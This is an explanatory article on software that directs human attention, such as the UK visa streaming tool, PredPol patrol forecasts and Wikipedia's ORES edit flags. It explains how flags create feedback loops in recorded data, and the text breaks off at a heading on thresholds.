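# AI systems that direct human attention, and the feedback loops they create

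## How AI decides what people look at, and how the results come back as data

An attention-directing system is software that scores, ranks or marks cases so that a limited number of people know which to look at first, or at all. Hospitals use such systems to pick out patients who may be getting worse, police forces to choose where to patrol, and child-protection agencies to sort incoming calls. A flag is the mark the system gives a case, such as an alert, a colour or a high place in a queue. Staff look at the flagged case, act on it and write down what they found. Their notes become data that the organisation often uses to judge the software or train its next version. This creates a feedback loop, in which a system's output changes the data that people later use to run, judge or retrain it.

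Attention-directing systems belong to a broader category that Ionescu, Forsberg and colleagues describe in *Visibility Allocation Systems* (2025), which covers all software that decides which data to show a person, including search engines and social media feeds. Unlike someone browsing a feed, the person using an attention-directing system has a job to do on the case, and what they do goes into an official file.

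### The visa streaming tool

From 2015 until August 2020 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, sorted visa applications with software that officials called the streaming tool. The best account of it is *An inspection of the Home Office’s Network Consolidation Programme* (Bolt, 2020), by the government's inspector of borders and immigration. The report describes an Access database, ordinary office software, that gave scores for an applicant's nationality, occupation, age, travel history and reason for travel. The tool also scored twelve months of enforcement data on "immigration harm" among similar applicants, which Immigration Enforcement updated every quarter. The combined scores produced a rating of red, amber or green.

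A human officer decided each application, but the approval rules and daily targets depended on its colour. Officers needed a manager's approval to grant a red application, or to refuse a green one if no adverse information had turned up. At Croydon, the hub for visitor visas, managers expected a trained officer to process 22.5 red or 54 green applications a day in the "other non-settlement" category. In a seven-and-a-half-hour day, that allows 20 minutes for each red application and about eight for each green one.

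Officials told Bolt in 2019 that officers granted 99.5% of green applications for visitor visas from Africa and 55% of red ones. He watched an officer grant two linked red applications and was satisfied that red did not mean automatic refusal. He was less sure that officers assessed all the green applications on their merits.

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a campaign group, and Foxglove, a legal non-profit, challenged the tool in court, partly over how a nationality came to count as risky. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), a ministerial authorisation let officials examine some nationalities more rigorously, and a nationality could be put on the list of suspect nationalities for a high number of "adverse events", which included visa refusals as well as overstays. Officers refused red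 applications more often, the refusals helped to keep the nationality on the list, and the list produced more red ratings. EIN's *Home Office suspends use of digital streaming tool for visa applications* quotes JCWI's legal policy director, Chai Patel, who called the bias "self-amplifying".

Some of this is documented. The Home Office told Foxglove in a letter that nationality was a relevant factor, and Bolt based his account of the scoring, approvals and targets on officials and internal papers. Guidance from October 2017 listed "issue rates" and "previous refusals" among the components of streaming, though Bolt does not explain how each affected the score. Other claims remained allegations. The BBC's *Home Office drops 'racist' algorithm from visa decisions* attributes to Foxglove the claim that applicants of a listed nationality were automatically rated red, while UK Human Rights Blog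 states it as fact. No one established that the colour itself made officers more likely to refuse, or that such refusals kept any particular country on the list. The Home Office never disclosed the weights, so outsiders could not check these claims.

According to EIN, the department said the tool only allocated applications and did not decide them. When the department withdrew the tool, government lawyers wrote that the redesign did not mean the home secretary accepted the allegations, in a letter quoted in Civil Service World's *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*. Patel said the withdrawal "effectively concedes the claim", though no court ruled on it.

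The replacement lends the allegation some indirect support. It sorts visit visa applications by "complexity". It ignored nationality at first, but the Home Office brought back a list of nationalities in October 2021. Neal (2023), in *An inspection of visit visa operations*, found that a country could be listed because of its asylum claim statistics or its rate of refusals under two paragraphs of the Immigration Rules on false documents and deception. Neal, who followed Bolt as inspector, thought the Home Office had "designed out" the ethical problems of the old tool. Fewer kinds of refusal now count, and the risk profiles he examined combined a suspect nationality with other details. But officers who look harder at one country's papers will find more of the forgeries in them, so scrutiny can still lead to refusals that bring more scrutiny. Since April 2025, officials have also routed family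 reunion applications by complexity (Home Office, *Complexity application routing solution*, 2025).

Neither tool learns from data by itself. The Home Office's *Complexity application routing solution (visits) (CARS(V)) (accessible)* (2023) describes the replacement as "basic algorithms" and not machine learning, and a minister told Parliament in a written answer that neither system used AI (Malhotra, *Visas*, 2024). A feedback loop can form without AI, because it needs only a score, a queue, and a file that someone later consults.

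### From the case to the record

Software uses the data on each case, which may be a patient, a pupil, a phone call or an edit to an encyclopedia, to give it a score, and a rule then determines which cases staff look at. With a threshold, staff look at every case above a set score, so a busy week can bring more cases than they can handle. With a ranking, they start with the highest score and work down until the shift ends, so in a quiet week they also read cases that scored low. Ionescu and colleagues treat these as two elementary operations, filtering and sorting, which designers combine into more complicated tools.

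Staff time sets a second cut-off that isn't in the software. Neal found that, among visit visa applications that arrived on 1 November 2022, officers had resolved 92% of the "non-complex" ones within 15 working days, but only 50% of the "complex" ones. Applicants whose cases got closer attention therefore tended to wait longer, even though both groups had paid the same standard fee.

Somebody then acts on the case, and what they record depends on what they are allowed to do. Junior officers handle the non-complex visa applications. Under Home Office guidance, they can grant a visa but not refuse one, and they must send doubtful cases to a senior colleague. At Liverpool, junior officers told Neal's inspectors that they never heard whether the cases they had sent up were complex after all. Colleagues in the same building had that information, and the junior officers could have used it.

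The record finally reaches the software. In a machine-learning system, engineers retrain the model, which means fitting it again to past outcomes. The streaming tool's quarterly update did something similar using a spreadsheet-like database. Outsiders can seldom see enough of this process to trace a feedback loop. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) examined all 409 entries in the Canadian government's public register of AI systems and found that the register describes the technology but obscures the discretion and training of the people who operate it.

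### Ten missing cases

Suppose an agency has 10,000 cases, and 1% of them (the base rate) have the problem it is looking for. Its software flags 90% of the cases that have the problem (its recall) and 9% of the cases that don't (its false-alarm rate).

| | True problem | No problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 891 | 981 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,009 | 9,019 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

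Staff get 981 flags, of which 90 are right. The precision, meaning the share of flagged cases that truly have the problem, is about 9%. This surprises people who have heard that the software catches nine problems in ten, but it follows from the rarity of the problem. In general:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The same software's precision rises to 53% where 10% of cases are true and falls to 1% where one case in a thousand is true. So a precision figure from one hospital or city does not apply to another with a different base rate, even if the software behaves identically in both.

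Real flags can have precision as low as this. Neal describes one visa profile that marked as complex every applicant of a certain nationality who sought a six-month visa at a certain application centre. The Home Office justified this on the grounds that around 6% of matching applicants had claimed asylum after getting a visa. Whether that warrants slower service for the other 94% depends on how one weighs the harms, which can't be calculated from these figures.

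At the agency with 10,000 cases, staff examine the 981 flagged cases, confirm problems in 90 and close the rest. Nobody opens the 9,019 unflagged cases. The agency's files then contain 90 known problems, all of them flagged, so a manager who calculates recall from those files gets 100%. But ten of the unflagged cases, about one in 900, also have problems. The agency will discover them only if something goes visibly wrong or it runs random audits (checks of cases picked by chance, whatever their score).

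The manager does see the 891 false alarms, and staff complain about them, so the obvious response is to raise the threshold. Suppose the software now flags 300 cases, 60 of them true. Precision has more than doubled, to 20%. Recall calculated from the files is still 100%, but the number of missed cases has risen from 10 to 40.

The streaming tool had a version of this problem with green applications. The internal guidance that Bolt quotes said that "Green cases should normally fall to be issued" and that refusals should be minimal if staff were refining and using the tool properly. An officer usually needed permission to refuse a green application, and had about eight minutes to find a reason. One would expect a 99.5% grant rate if the tool sorted applications very well, but also if officers had more or less stopped checking them.

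### What people record and what happens

There are two routes by which a flag alters data, and they call for different remedies.

A flag can change what people record, because staff learn the truth only about the cases they examine. The data then contain answers only for those cases, which statisticians call selective labels. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on predictions that alter their own data, gives the example of lending, where later data may include only the loans that a bank approved. Similarly, the Home Office can count overstayers among the people it admitted, but it cannot count how many of those it refused a visa would have gone home on time. This can happen even if the flag changes nobody's behaviour. Organisations can fill the gap by opening some unflagged files or lending to some applicants the model would turn down, but the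 extra files take staff time and some of the loans may not be repaid.

A flag can also change the outcome it predicts. For example, when a bank's model flags an applicant as a high default risk, the bank may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. This is called performative prediction, a term from a paper by Perdomo and colleagues for predictions that change the outcome or the data they are about. Collecting more data can't show whether the same borrower would have defaulted at the ordinary rate, because the borrower never had that rate. The bank can only estimate the answer from comparable people.

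Fybish and Susnjak treat both as feedback loops within one field, and the field has a compact way of writing the problem down. Ordinarily engineers choose a model's parameters, θ, so as to make its average error small on a fixed body of data. Once a prediction affects the world, the data depend on θ as well. Write D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears after a model with parameters θ goes into use, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's error on a single case z. The performative risk is then

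PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

The parameters affect both the error and the data, so the risk can fall either because the predictions improved or because outcomes shifted to match them. The bank's model looks more accurate when its high-risk borrowers default, including those who defaulted because of the interest rate they were charged.

Either route can show up in monitoring as drift, a change over time in the data a system receives or in how its inputs relate to outcomes. Drift can also have outside causes, such as an ageing population in a hospital's area. An operator can't tell from a chart of monthly accuracy whether drift came from one of these routes or from an outside cause.

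### Loops that confirm and loops that cancel

In a reinforcing loop, a flag produces evidence that seems to confirm it. Fybish and Susnjak illustrate this with software that estimates a patient's chance of dying. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. If the patient then dies, the death is recorded as a correct prediction.

In a self-cancelling loop, by contrast, acting on a flag prevents the predicted event, so the flag looks wrong. Their example is software that predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital. Suppose it flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would have returned, and follow-up visits prevent half of those returns. The records will show 15 correct flags and 85 mistakes. Someone judging the software by these records will think it predicts poorly, and a model retrained on them will give similar patients lower risk scores. If the hospital then drops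 the follow-up visits, more patients will return.

Selective labels can drive a reinforcing loop even when the people being flagged don't change. Suppose applicants of two nationalities are exactly alike, and 20 of every 100 applications from each have a fault serious enough for refusal. The first nationality is on the suspect list, so officers read its files slowly and find 18 of the 20 faults. The second is not on the list, so officers read its files quickly and find 6. The recorded refusal rates are 18% and 6%. If the rule lists every nationality with a recorded refusal rate above 10%, the first stays on the list and the second stays off it every year.

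The gap in this example persists but does not grow. It would grow only if each round of refusals brought still closer scrutiny in the next, as patrols do in a well-known mathematical model of runaway feedback in policing. Scrutiny cannot keep increasing here because the scale has only three colours, with red at the top. Patel's word "self-amplifying" could describe a nationality's rise towards red, but once it is rated red, UK Human Rights Blog's word "locked" seems more accurate. The same two refusal rates could also arise if one nationality's applicants really did have three times as many faults, and the rates alone cannot show whether closer scrutiny or more faults caused the gap.

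### Isolating the effect of a flag

Foxglove pointed to the gap in success rates between green and red applications as a sign of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The gap alone isn't enough to show this. If the tool worked at all, the applications it marked red were weaker, and officers would have refused more of them even without seeing a colour. Measuring the flag's effect requires comparing applications that are alike except for the flag.

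A randomised trial can measure how much seeing the software's score changes staff decisions. The software scores every case, and chance decides whether staff see the result. Suppose the Home Office had taken 1,000 visa applications that scored red, shown officers the colour on 500 and hidden it on the other 500, and officers had refused 45% of the first group and 38% of the second. The best estimate is that showing the colour added seven percentage points to the refusal rate. The margin of error is about six points either way, so a careful department would want a larger trial before acting on the result. It would also have to decide whether to randomise individual files or whole teams. An officer who handles both kinds of file may learn which applications tend to score red and judge the files without a colour in the same way. Assigning whole teams avoids some of that but requires many teams.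 There is also an ethical objection that if the flag helps, the trial withholds help from some of the people who need it. This matters more in a hospital than in a visa office, and less where staff could not have reached every flagged case anyway.

When a trial is impossible, regression discontinuity can sometimes be used instead if the software flags cases at a threshold. This method compares cases just above and just below the threshold. If the software flags cases at 70, a case that scored 71 and one that scored 69 are nearly the same, but only the first is flagged. A sudden jump in the outcome at 70 is therefore the effect of the flag for cases near the threshold. Staff may also ignore some flags and review some unflagged cases. If crossing the threshold raises the chance of review from 20% to 70%, dividing the jump by 0.5 gives the effect of the review itself.

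The method works only if nothing else changes at the same score and nobody can deliberately move cases across the threshold. It also reveals little about cases far from the threshold. If the tool did rate some nationalities red automatically, there were no applicants with similar scores on the other side to compare them with, so a comparison at the threshold would have missed the people at the centre of the lawsuit.

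Both designs need an outcome that somebody records whether or not staff looked, such as a death or a return to hospital. The number of faults found can't be used to measure how many faults there are, because it depends on where staff looked.

Comparing figures from before and after a system's arrival does not isolate the system's effect, because other things change too. The Home Office withdrew the streaming tool in August 2020, when, as Neal notes, pandemic travel restrictions had sharply reduced applications. Travel then recovered, demand in some markets ran as much as 700% above forecast, and the department was short of staff. Any difference between refusal rates in 2019 and 2022 combines the effects of these changes with the effect of withdrawing the tool. Organisations also tend to buy such software after an unusually bad year, and the following year is usually better whatever they do.

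Comparing the change at an office that adopted the software with the change at a similar office that never used it helps with both problems. It doesn't help when the software has altered how hard people look, because then the two offices aren't counting the same thing.

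## Police patrol forecasts

The visa tool's feedback loop could go no further than a red rating, but a police force that plans patrols from its own crime records can keep moving officers into one area until none are left elsewhere.

Place-based forecasting software divides a city into small boxes and estimates how much crime to expect in each one during the next shift. A well-documented example is the method behind PredPol, an American product that its makers renamed Geolitica in 2021. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe how it worked in Los Angeles, with boxes 150 metres square. The expected rate of crime in box n at time t is

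λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where the sum runs over the past crimes in that box, at times tᵢ. The background rate μₙ is high in boxes that have had a lot of crime over the past year. Each recent crime then adds some extra risk, which fades with time, as aftershocks do after an earthquake. θ is the number of further crimes that one crime sets off on average, and ω sets how fast the effect fades. At four every morning the software re-estimated these numbers from the previous 365 days of records and ranked the boxes. Officers got a printed map of the top 20 and were encouraged to spend their spare time there.

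The formula has no term for patrols. A box may have many recorded crimes because residents contacted the police or because officers spent a lot of time there, and the formula treats both cases the same way. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) calls the first kind of record a reported incident and the second a discovered incident. A burglary is normally recorded because the victim reports it, and drug possession because an officer finds it. Discovered incidents are selective labels, since officers can only discover crimes in places they visit.

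### Two areas and one officer

Ensign and colleagues reduced the problem to one officer, two areas and an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a past crime record, red for area A and black for area B. Every morning someone draws a ball at random and puts it back, and the officer goes to the area of that colour. If the officer discovers an incident, the urn gains another ball of the same colour.

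Suppose the areas have exactly the same amount of crime, so that a visit to either turns up an incident half the time, and each starts with two balls. One possible week begins like this:

| Day | Balls for A and B | Chance of going to A | Officer goes to | Officer finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 2 | 50% | A | an incident |
| 2 | 3 and 2 | 60% | A | nothing |
| 3 | 3 and 2 | 60% | A | an incident |
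| 4 | 4 and 2 | 67% | B | nothing |
| 5 | 4 and 2 | 67% | A | an incident |
| 6 | 5 and 2 | 71% | | |

By the sixth day the officer has a 71% chance of going to A, although A is no worse than B. In another week B might have come out ahead by chance. The numbers don't tend to even out, because B can gain a ball only when the officer goes there.

When the true rates are equal, the share of patrols eventually settles at a random level, drawn from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. Starting from two of each, there is about a 43% chance that one area's share settles above 70%. With a long history, chance matters less and the share stays close to where it started. Ensign and colleagues took two areas of Oakland, California, with 609 and 379 past incidents. Even if crime were equal in both areas, the urn would keep sending about 62% of patrols to the first.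 Like the suspect list of nationalities, this loop preserves a gap without widening it.

The gap does widen when the true rates differ, even slightly. Say a visit finds an incident 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. With equal numbers of balls, B supplies 52.4% of the new ones, which is its correct share of the crime. But once B has 52.4% of the balls it also gets 52.4% of the visits, each of them a little more productive than a visit to A, so it supplies 54.8% of the next ones. If s is B's current share of the balls, its share of new balls is

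sλ_B ÷ (sλ_B + (1 − s)λ_A)

and this is larger than s whenever λ_B is larger than λ_A and both areas still have balls. The difference in crime counts twice, once through the visits and once through what each visit finds. Ensign and colleagues prove that the urn ends up sending the officer to B with probability 1.

That result describes an endless run, and at these rates the urn approaches it very slowly. Ignoring luck, an urn that starts with ten balls for each area and directs one patrol a day would need about 37 years to reach a 60–40 split, and billions of years to reach 90–10. Discarding old records speeds up the shift because each new record then counts for more. PredPol used a limited window of data, which Ensign and colleagues imitated by giving every ball a 1% chance of disappearing each round. They ran this version 1,000 times over 1,000 days, with estimated drug-crime rates of 3.69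 and 2.82 incidents a day for the two Oakland areas. The runs converged on sending every patrol to the busier area, although its correct share was 56.7%. The loop's practical effect therefore depends on how different the areas are and how quickly the software discards old records.

### Adding reports from the public

Residents report crime whether or not an officer is nearby. Their reports therefore add balls for both areas every day and pull the split back towards the true one. Let w be the weight that the software gives to reported incidents and 1 − w the weight it gives to discovered ones. B's share of patrols then settles at the value of s that satisfies

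s = [(1 − w)λ_B s + wλ_B] ÷ [(1 − w)(λ_B s + λ_A(1 − s)) + w(λ_A + λ_B)]

With the 10% and 11% areas, this gives:

| Weight on public reports | Long-run share of patrols sent to B |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 62.4% |
| 50% | 53.6% |
| All | 52.4% (correct) |

Giving reports even a small weight stops the runaway feedback. Some error remains as long as discoveries count at all, because more visits still lead to more discoveries. Ensign and colleagues stress this error, but when reports and discoveries have equal weight, it is only about one percentage point here and about three for the Oakland pair. They also simulated PredPol's formula, which appeared prone to runaway feedback even when many reports were included.

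All of these figures depend on the assumptions that people report crime in proportion to how much there is and that patrols don't affect whether they report it. Ensign and colleagues suspect the second assumption makes the results look better than they are.

### Discounting what patrols find

Their correction comes straight from the arithmetic. Let p be the chance that the officer goes to A today. The chance of a new record from A is pλ_A, and from B it is (1 − p)λ_B. The ratio between them is

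[p ÷ (1 − p)] × [λ_A ÷ λ_B]

The department wants to know the second factor, while the first only reflects where it sent its officer. The department can cancel the first factor by keeping each discovery in A with probability 1 − p and each discovery in B with probability p. The chances of a kept discovery in A and B are then p(1 − p)λ_A and (1 − p)pλ_B, and their ratio is λ_A ÷ λ_B. In the urn, this means drawing a second ball after each discovery and adding a new ball only if the two drawn balls have different colours.

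If an officer visits area A on 900 days out of 1,000 and area B on the other 100, and a visit to either area finds an incident 10% of the time, the officer will discover about 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. Keeping a tenth of the incidents from A and nine tenths of those from B leaves about nine from each, which correctly shows the areas as equal. Incidents reported by the public don't need this adjustment, because the reports don't depend on where the officer was.

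This method has the drawback of discarding 82 of the 100 records. A department could instead keep them all and divide each one by the chance of a visit, which survey statisticians call Horvitz–Thompson estimation. Then 90 ÷ 0.9 and 10 ÷ 0.1 both come to 100. But a single discovery in an area with a 1% chance of a visit would count as 100, so estimates for neglected areas would vary widely. Neither method can estimate crime in an area that officers never visit.

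Ensign and colleagues tested the filter on simulated PredPol forecasts for Oakland in 300 year-long runs, without changing the formula. With the filter, the forecasts fluctuated around the correct split, though they were still noisy. More seriously, the filter corrects for how often officers visit an area but not for what they do there. If they search twice as many people per visit in A, they will find more crime there, and the filter won't correct that distortion. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail once discoveries stop tracking the true crime rate.

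### Too few officers, and patrols that deter

Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues (2018), in *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems*, consider a different limit on what police can find. In their main model, each officer sent to a district finds one incident until none are left, so the number found is the smaller of the number of incidents and the number of officers. Suppose two districts each have 10 incidents. If the force sends 12 officers to the first and 4 to the second, it records 10 incidents in the first and 4 in the second. Someone comparing only those records would think the first district had two and a half times as much crime.

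When four officers record four incidents, the true number may be higher, so the algorithm that Elzayn and colleagues propose treats the count as "at least four". It assumes that the daily number of incidents follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for separate events that occur at a steady average rate. For each district, it finds the average that best fits the whole history of exact and "at least" counts, then uses those averages to plan the next day's patrols. Elzayn and colleagues prove that the estimates converge on the true averages despite the feedback. If the plan would send nobody to some district, the algorithm repeats the previous day's plan instead, because without patrols that district's estimate would stop updating and might stay wrong.

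The proof depends heavily on the Poisson assumption. Elzayn and colleagues show that, without some assumption about the shape of the distribution, a method can guarantee a fair result only by sending very large numbers of officers to each district in turn, which is impractical. Daily counts in Philadelphia's crime records from 2006 to 2016 fitted a Poisson distribution well, and the algorithm converged quickly on them. The test treated those records as the true amount of crime, so it doesn't show how well the method would work when crimes go unreported.

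Elzayn and colleagues consider patrols fair when someone who commits a crime faces roughly the same chance of arrest in every district. Ensign and colleagues, who use the urn model, instead want patrols in proportion to crime.

Both models assume that policing does not affect the crime rate. D'Amour and colleagues dropped that assumption in a 2020 simulation called "attention allocation". *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023) describes a simple version in which the rate of incidents at a location is inversely proportional to the attention it got in the previous round. Suppose a force has four patrols and two locations, and the number of incidents at each location is 12 divided by its number of patrols in the previous round. With three patrols at the first and one at the second, the next counts are 4 and 12. If the force then sends patrols in proportion to the counts,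 it sends one and three, and the counts become 12 and 4. The cycle repeats indefinitely, with most patrols going to the location that had more incidents in the previous round. A forecast based on a year of records would smooth out most of these swings, but a patrolled location would still look safer than it would be without patrols.

Deterrence therefore creates a loop that cancels itself, unlike the reinforcing loop in the urn model. Which effect is stronger depends largely on what the police record. More patrols lead to more recorded crime if a force counts drug finds, but may lead to less if it counts reported burglaries.

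How far ahead the force plans also matters. *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares several ways of allocating attention in a simulation of this kind, where each unit of attention catches or prevents one incident. The method that was fairest in the short term was among the least fair in the long term.

### Oakland, Baltimore and the defenders' reply

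In 2016, before the urn model, Kristian Lum and William Isaac made this problem well known by simulating the use of PredPol to look for drug crime in Oakland. As Ensign and colleagues describe it, Lum and Isaac gave the algorithm the city's historical records and compared its forecasts with a synthetic population of likely drug users, built from public-health data. As the simulated officers' discoveries went back into the data, the forecasts moved away from the true pattern of drug use and kept sending police to the same neighbourhoods, which were mainly poor and minority.

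Jeffrey Brantingham and George Mohler, who co-founded PredPol, replied in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, written with Matthew Valasik. They point out that most place-based systems use data on crimes that the public reports, such as burglary, robbery and assault. They accept that a loop may still be possible, but say it would then draw police towards places where residents are asking for help.

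I̶t is a good answer to the Oakland simulation in particular, which used a type of crime that police mostly discover for themselves.

It is weaker as a general defence because departments and vendors often keep their methods private. Elzayn and colleagues note that outsiders can't always tell whether a deployed system uses arrest data.

Public reports also have gaps. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Akpinar and colleagues on simulated crime in Bogotá. Districts where victims seldom went to the police got fewer predicted hot spots, whatever their true level of crime. This can happen without a feedback loop, but one could arise if policing changed people's willingness to report, for example if rough treatment by officers made residents stop calling.

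Semsar and colleagues ran a simulation on Baltimore's crime records to compare PredPol's method with ordinary hot-spot policing, which maps where recent crime has been densest. Each simulated day, officers detected some of the real recorded crimes near them, residents reported either 40% of crimes or none, and the detected and reported crimes determined the next day's patrols. After 300 days, both methods had concentrated the police in fewer places. Averaged over the period, PredPol was the most accurate method in seven of eight scenarios and had the smallest racial gap in police presence in five. In some scenarios, the extra police went to White neighbourhoods.

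Semsar and colleagues warn that PredPol's bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer run. Their detailed results are less clear-cut, because in most scenarios the racial gap in police presence changed fastest under a hot-spot map based on one month of data. A city that drops its forecasting software and goes back to crime maps will still have a feedback loop.

### The Los Angeles trial

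Researchers have so far used only mathematics and simulation to show that a runaway loop follows from certain assumptions. The field studies have not measured one in a working police force.

The main field study took place in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Mohler and colleagues had the algorithm and a crime analyst each draw a map of 20 boxes per shift. Each day, officers received one of the two maps, chosen at random, and didn't know that there were two kinds. The trial covered 510 days and included burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

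The algorithm chose boxes better than the analysts did. In the Southwest division, its boxes contained 4.7% of crimes on days when officers used the analyst's map, while the analyst's boxes contained 2.1% on days when officers used the algorithm's. When officers patrolled the algorithm's boxes, its figure fell to 3.9%. Mohler and colleagues expected such a fall, because patrols should prevent some of the predicted crime. This would be a small feedback loop in which acting on a forecast makes it less accurate. But the drop from 4.7% to 3.9% is the difference between 46 crimes out of 986 and 38 out of 981, which could easily be chance.

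The trial is best known for a 7.4% reduction in crime, which Mohler and colleagues estimated from how crime varied with the minutes that officers spent in the algorithm's boxes. They found about one fewer crime per 1,000 minutes. At the average level of patrol, that meant 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, compared with an estimated 58.17 a week with no such patrols. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, mistakenly presents the 7.4% as a comparison with patrols based on the analysts' maps. The equivalent reduction for those maps was about 3.5% and not statistically significant. Brantingham and colleagues later acknowledged that the data were too imprecise to show that the algorithm's reduction was larger.

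Another problem is that the experiment randomized which map officers got, but not how long they spent in the boxes. Officers patrolled the boxes when they had time to spare, and they would have had less spare time on days with a lot of crime. That alone could make patrol time and crime move in opposite directions. The accuracy results don't have this weakness, so I would put more weight on them.

 

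Brantingham and colleagues used the same trial to look for racial bias in arrests. The proportions of Black, Latino and White people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Total arrests in each division were about the same or slightly lower on algorithm days, but arrests inside the boxes were roughly twice as high when the algorithm chose the boxes. More crime also took place in the algorithm's boxes. Arrests per reported crime were similar in the algorithm's and analysts' boxes in two divisions, and lower in the algorithm's boxes in the third (8.5% against 14.9%).

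This is reasonable evidence that switching from the analysts' maps to the algorithm's did not change who got arrested over those months. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show the arrests were unbiased to begin with. It also leaves out stops and searches that ended without an arrest. Semsar and colleagues add that the study did not cover where police end up after long use of the software.

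The design could hardly have detected a slow build-up, because crimes recorded on algorithm days went into the same database that both the analysts and the algorithm used on later days, so any build-up would have affected both sides of the comparison. Of the algorithm's boxes, 97% appeared again the next day and 62% were still there after 30 days, compared with 27% and 3% of the analysts'. A feedback loop would produce that persistence, but so would a formula that relies on a year of data about places where crime really is common.

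Arrests inside the boxes doubled, so if the software had used arrests instead of reported thefts, those boxes would have gained records about twice as fast.

### Forecasts that nobody followed

Plainfield, New Jersey, bought the same software but hardly used it, according to its police. The city is therefore a useful test of the software's accuracy, because patrols had little chance to prevent the predicted crimes or discover extra ones. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compares 23,631 forecasts from February to December 2018 with the city's crime reports. It leaves out the 129 forecasts whose boxes an officer happened to visit in time. A forecast counts as correct if the predicted type of crime occurred in the box during the shift.

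Fewer than 100 forecasts were correct, which is under half a percent. The rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault, and 0.1% for burglary. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) quotes David Guarino, a Plainfield police captain, who doubted that the software had helped the department.

The low precision is partly due to base rates. Plainfield got about 80 forecasts a day but never recorded more than 22 crimes of any kind in one day, so most forecasts had to be wrong. The recall was 10%, since 34 of the 336 reported crimes of the relevant types matched a forecast. This is close to the algorithm's best result in the Mohler trials, where it predicted 9.8% of crimes in one English police division. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, it predicted 46 crimes over 117 days with 40 boxes a day, a precision of about 1%. So the method that beat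 the analysts in Los Angeles would also have scored very poorly on The Markup's main measure. The two cities differ in size, crime types and number of boxes, so this is only a rough comparison. A fairer test for Plainfield would have compared the forecasts with a simple map of the previous year's crime.

The Plainfield data can't show whether loops occur, because forecasts that nobody follows don't affect the records. The city's crime reports also didn't record whether an officer or a member of the public had reported each incident, so nobody can apply Ensign and colleagues' correction or check the defenders' reply. Patrol records are scarce too. Of the 38 departments The Markup asked, only Plainfield supplied more than a couple of days' worth. In an earlier investigation of 11 departments, The Markup found that arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not the software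 had predicted a crime there that day, so officers elsewhere may have been ignoring the forecasts as well.

### Use up to 2026

Geolitica, formerly PredPol, planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, better known for gunshot alerts, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving its customers to ResourceRouter, a patrol-planning product. SoundThinking told The Markup that it had not bought Geolitica's crime-prediction code, but it had already bought a competing forecasting product, HunchLab, in 2018. The end of the PredPol name is therefore little evidence of how many American departments still plan patrols from forecasts. In July 2026, the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* still treated predictive policing as a current strategy and called it "among the most debated, and most frequently misunderstood".

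The British evidence is older and more limited. The 9.8% result came from the Maidstone division in Kent, where Mohler and colleagues compared the algorithm with a police analyst in early 2013. The analyst, who worked mainly from intelligence about known offenders, predicted 6.8% of crimes. Officers in Kent did not receive the maps during the test, so it measured accuracy and could not show whether patrols affected crime or crime records.

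Some newer American systems pick out people instead of places. EU law restricts this practice when it involves predicting whether an individual will offend. A September 2026 post on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relays a report by 404 Media that US Border Patrol units analyse people's financial activity and other data, then give local police the names of drivers worth stopping. The drivers are not suspected of any specific crime. The defenders' reply about publicly reported crime would not apply to such a system, because officers discover anything found in a stopped car themselves, rather than learning of it from a public report.

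## Wikipedia's flags on suspect edits

Wikipedia publishes the history of every article, including who undid whose edit. Researchers have used that history to measure how much a flag on a suspect edit changes the decisions of the people who see it. Outsiders can't easily measure how a crime forecast affected the crime records, because police forces seldom publish where their officers went.

Almost anyone can edit Wikipedia. Volunteers called patrollers check new edits and can revert any they think have damaged an article, restoring the earlier version. *ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2019) reports 290,000 edits a day across all languages. Checking them all would take 483 hours a day, even at ten edits a minute. If software picked out the most suspicious tenth for patrollers to check, that would fall to about 48 hours, and they would still see almost all of the most blatant vandalism.

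### From a score to a coloured dot

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, runs a set of models called the Objective Revision Evaluation Service (ORES). The ORES damage model estimates the probability that each edit is damaging, as a score from 0 to 1. The model uses features of the edit, such as swear words and informal language, and features of the editor.

Developers can easily test how the model treats different editors by changing one of these inputs and leaving the rest alone. In one example from Halfaker and Geiger, an edit scored 6.1% if its author had an account and 8.8% if not. An earlier type of model was far worse, flagging nearly every edit in a test set when the team re-entered them all as the work of an unregistered or new editor. The team found this only because editors had complained about bias.

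Someone still has to choose a threshold. On English Wikipedia, a threshold of about 0.3 flagged 12% of edits and caught 75% of the damaging ones, but only about one flagged edit in five was damaging. The Recent Changes page, which lists new edits as they arrive, uses several thresholds. Patrollers who turn on its filters see a coloured dot beside a suspect edit: yellow for "maybe damaging", orange for "likely damaging" and red for "very likely damaging". Precision rises and recall falls from yellow to red. By default the page shows only the orange and red dots.

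### What happened at the thresholds

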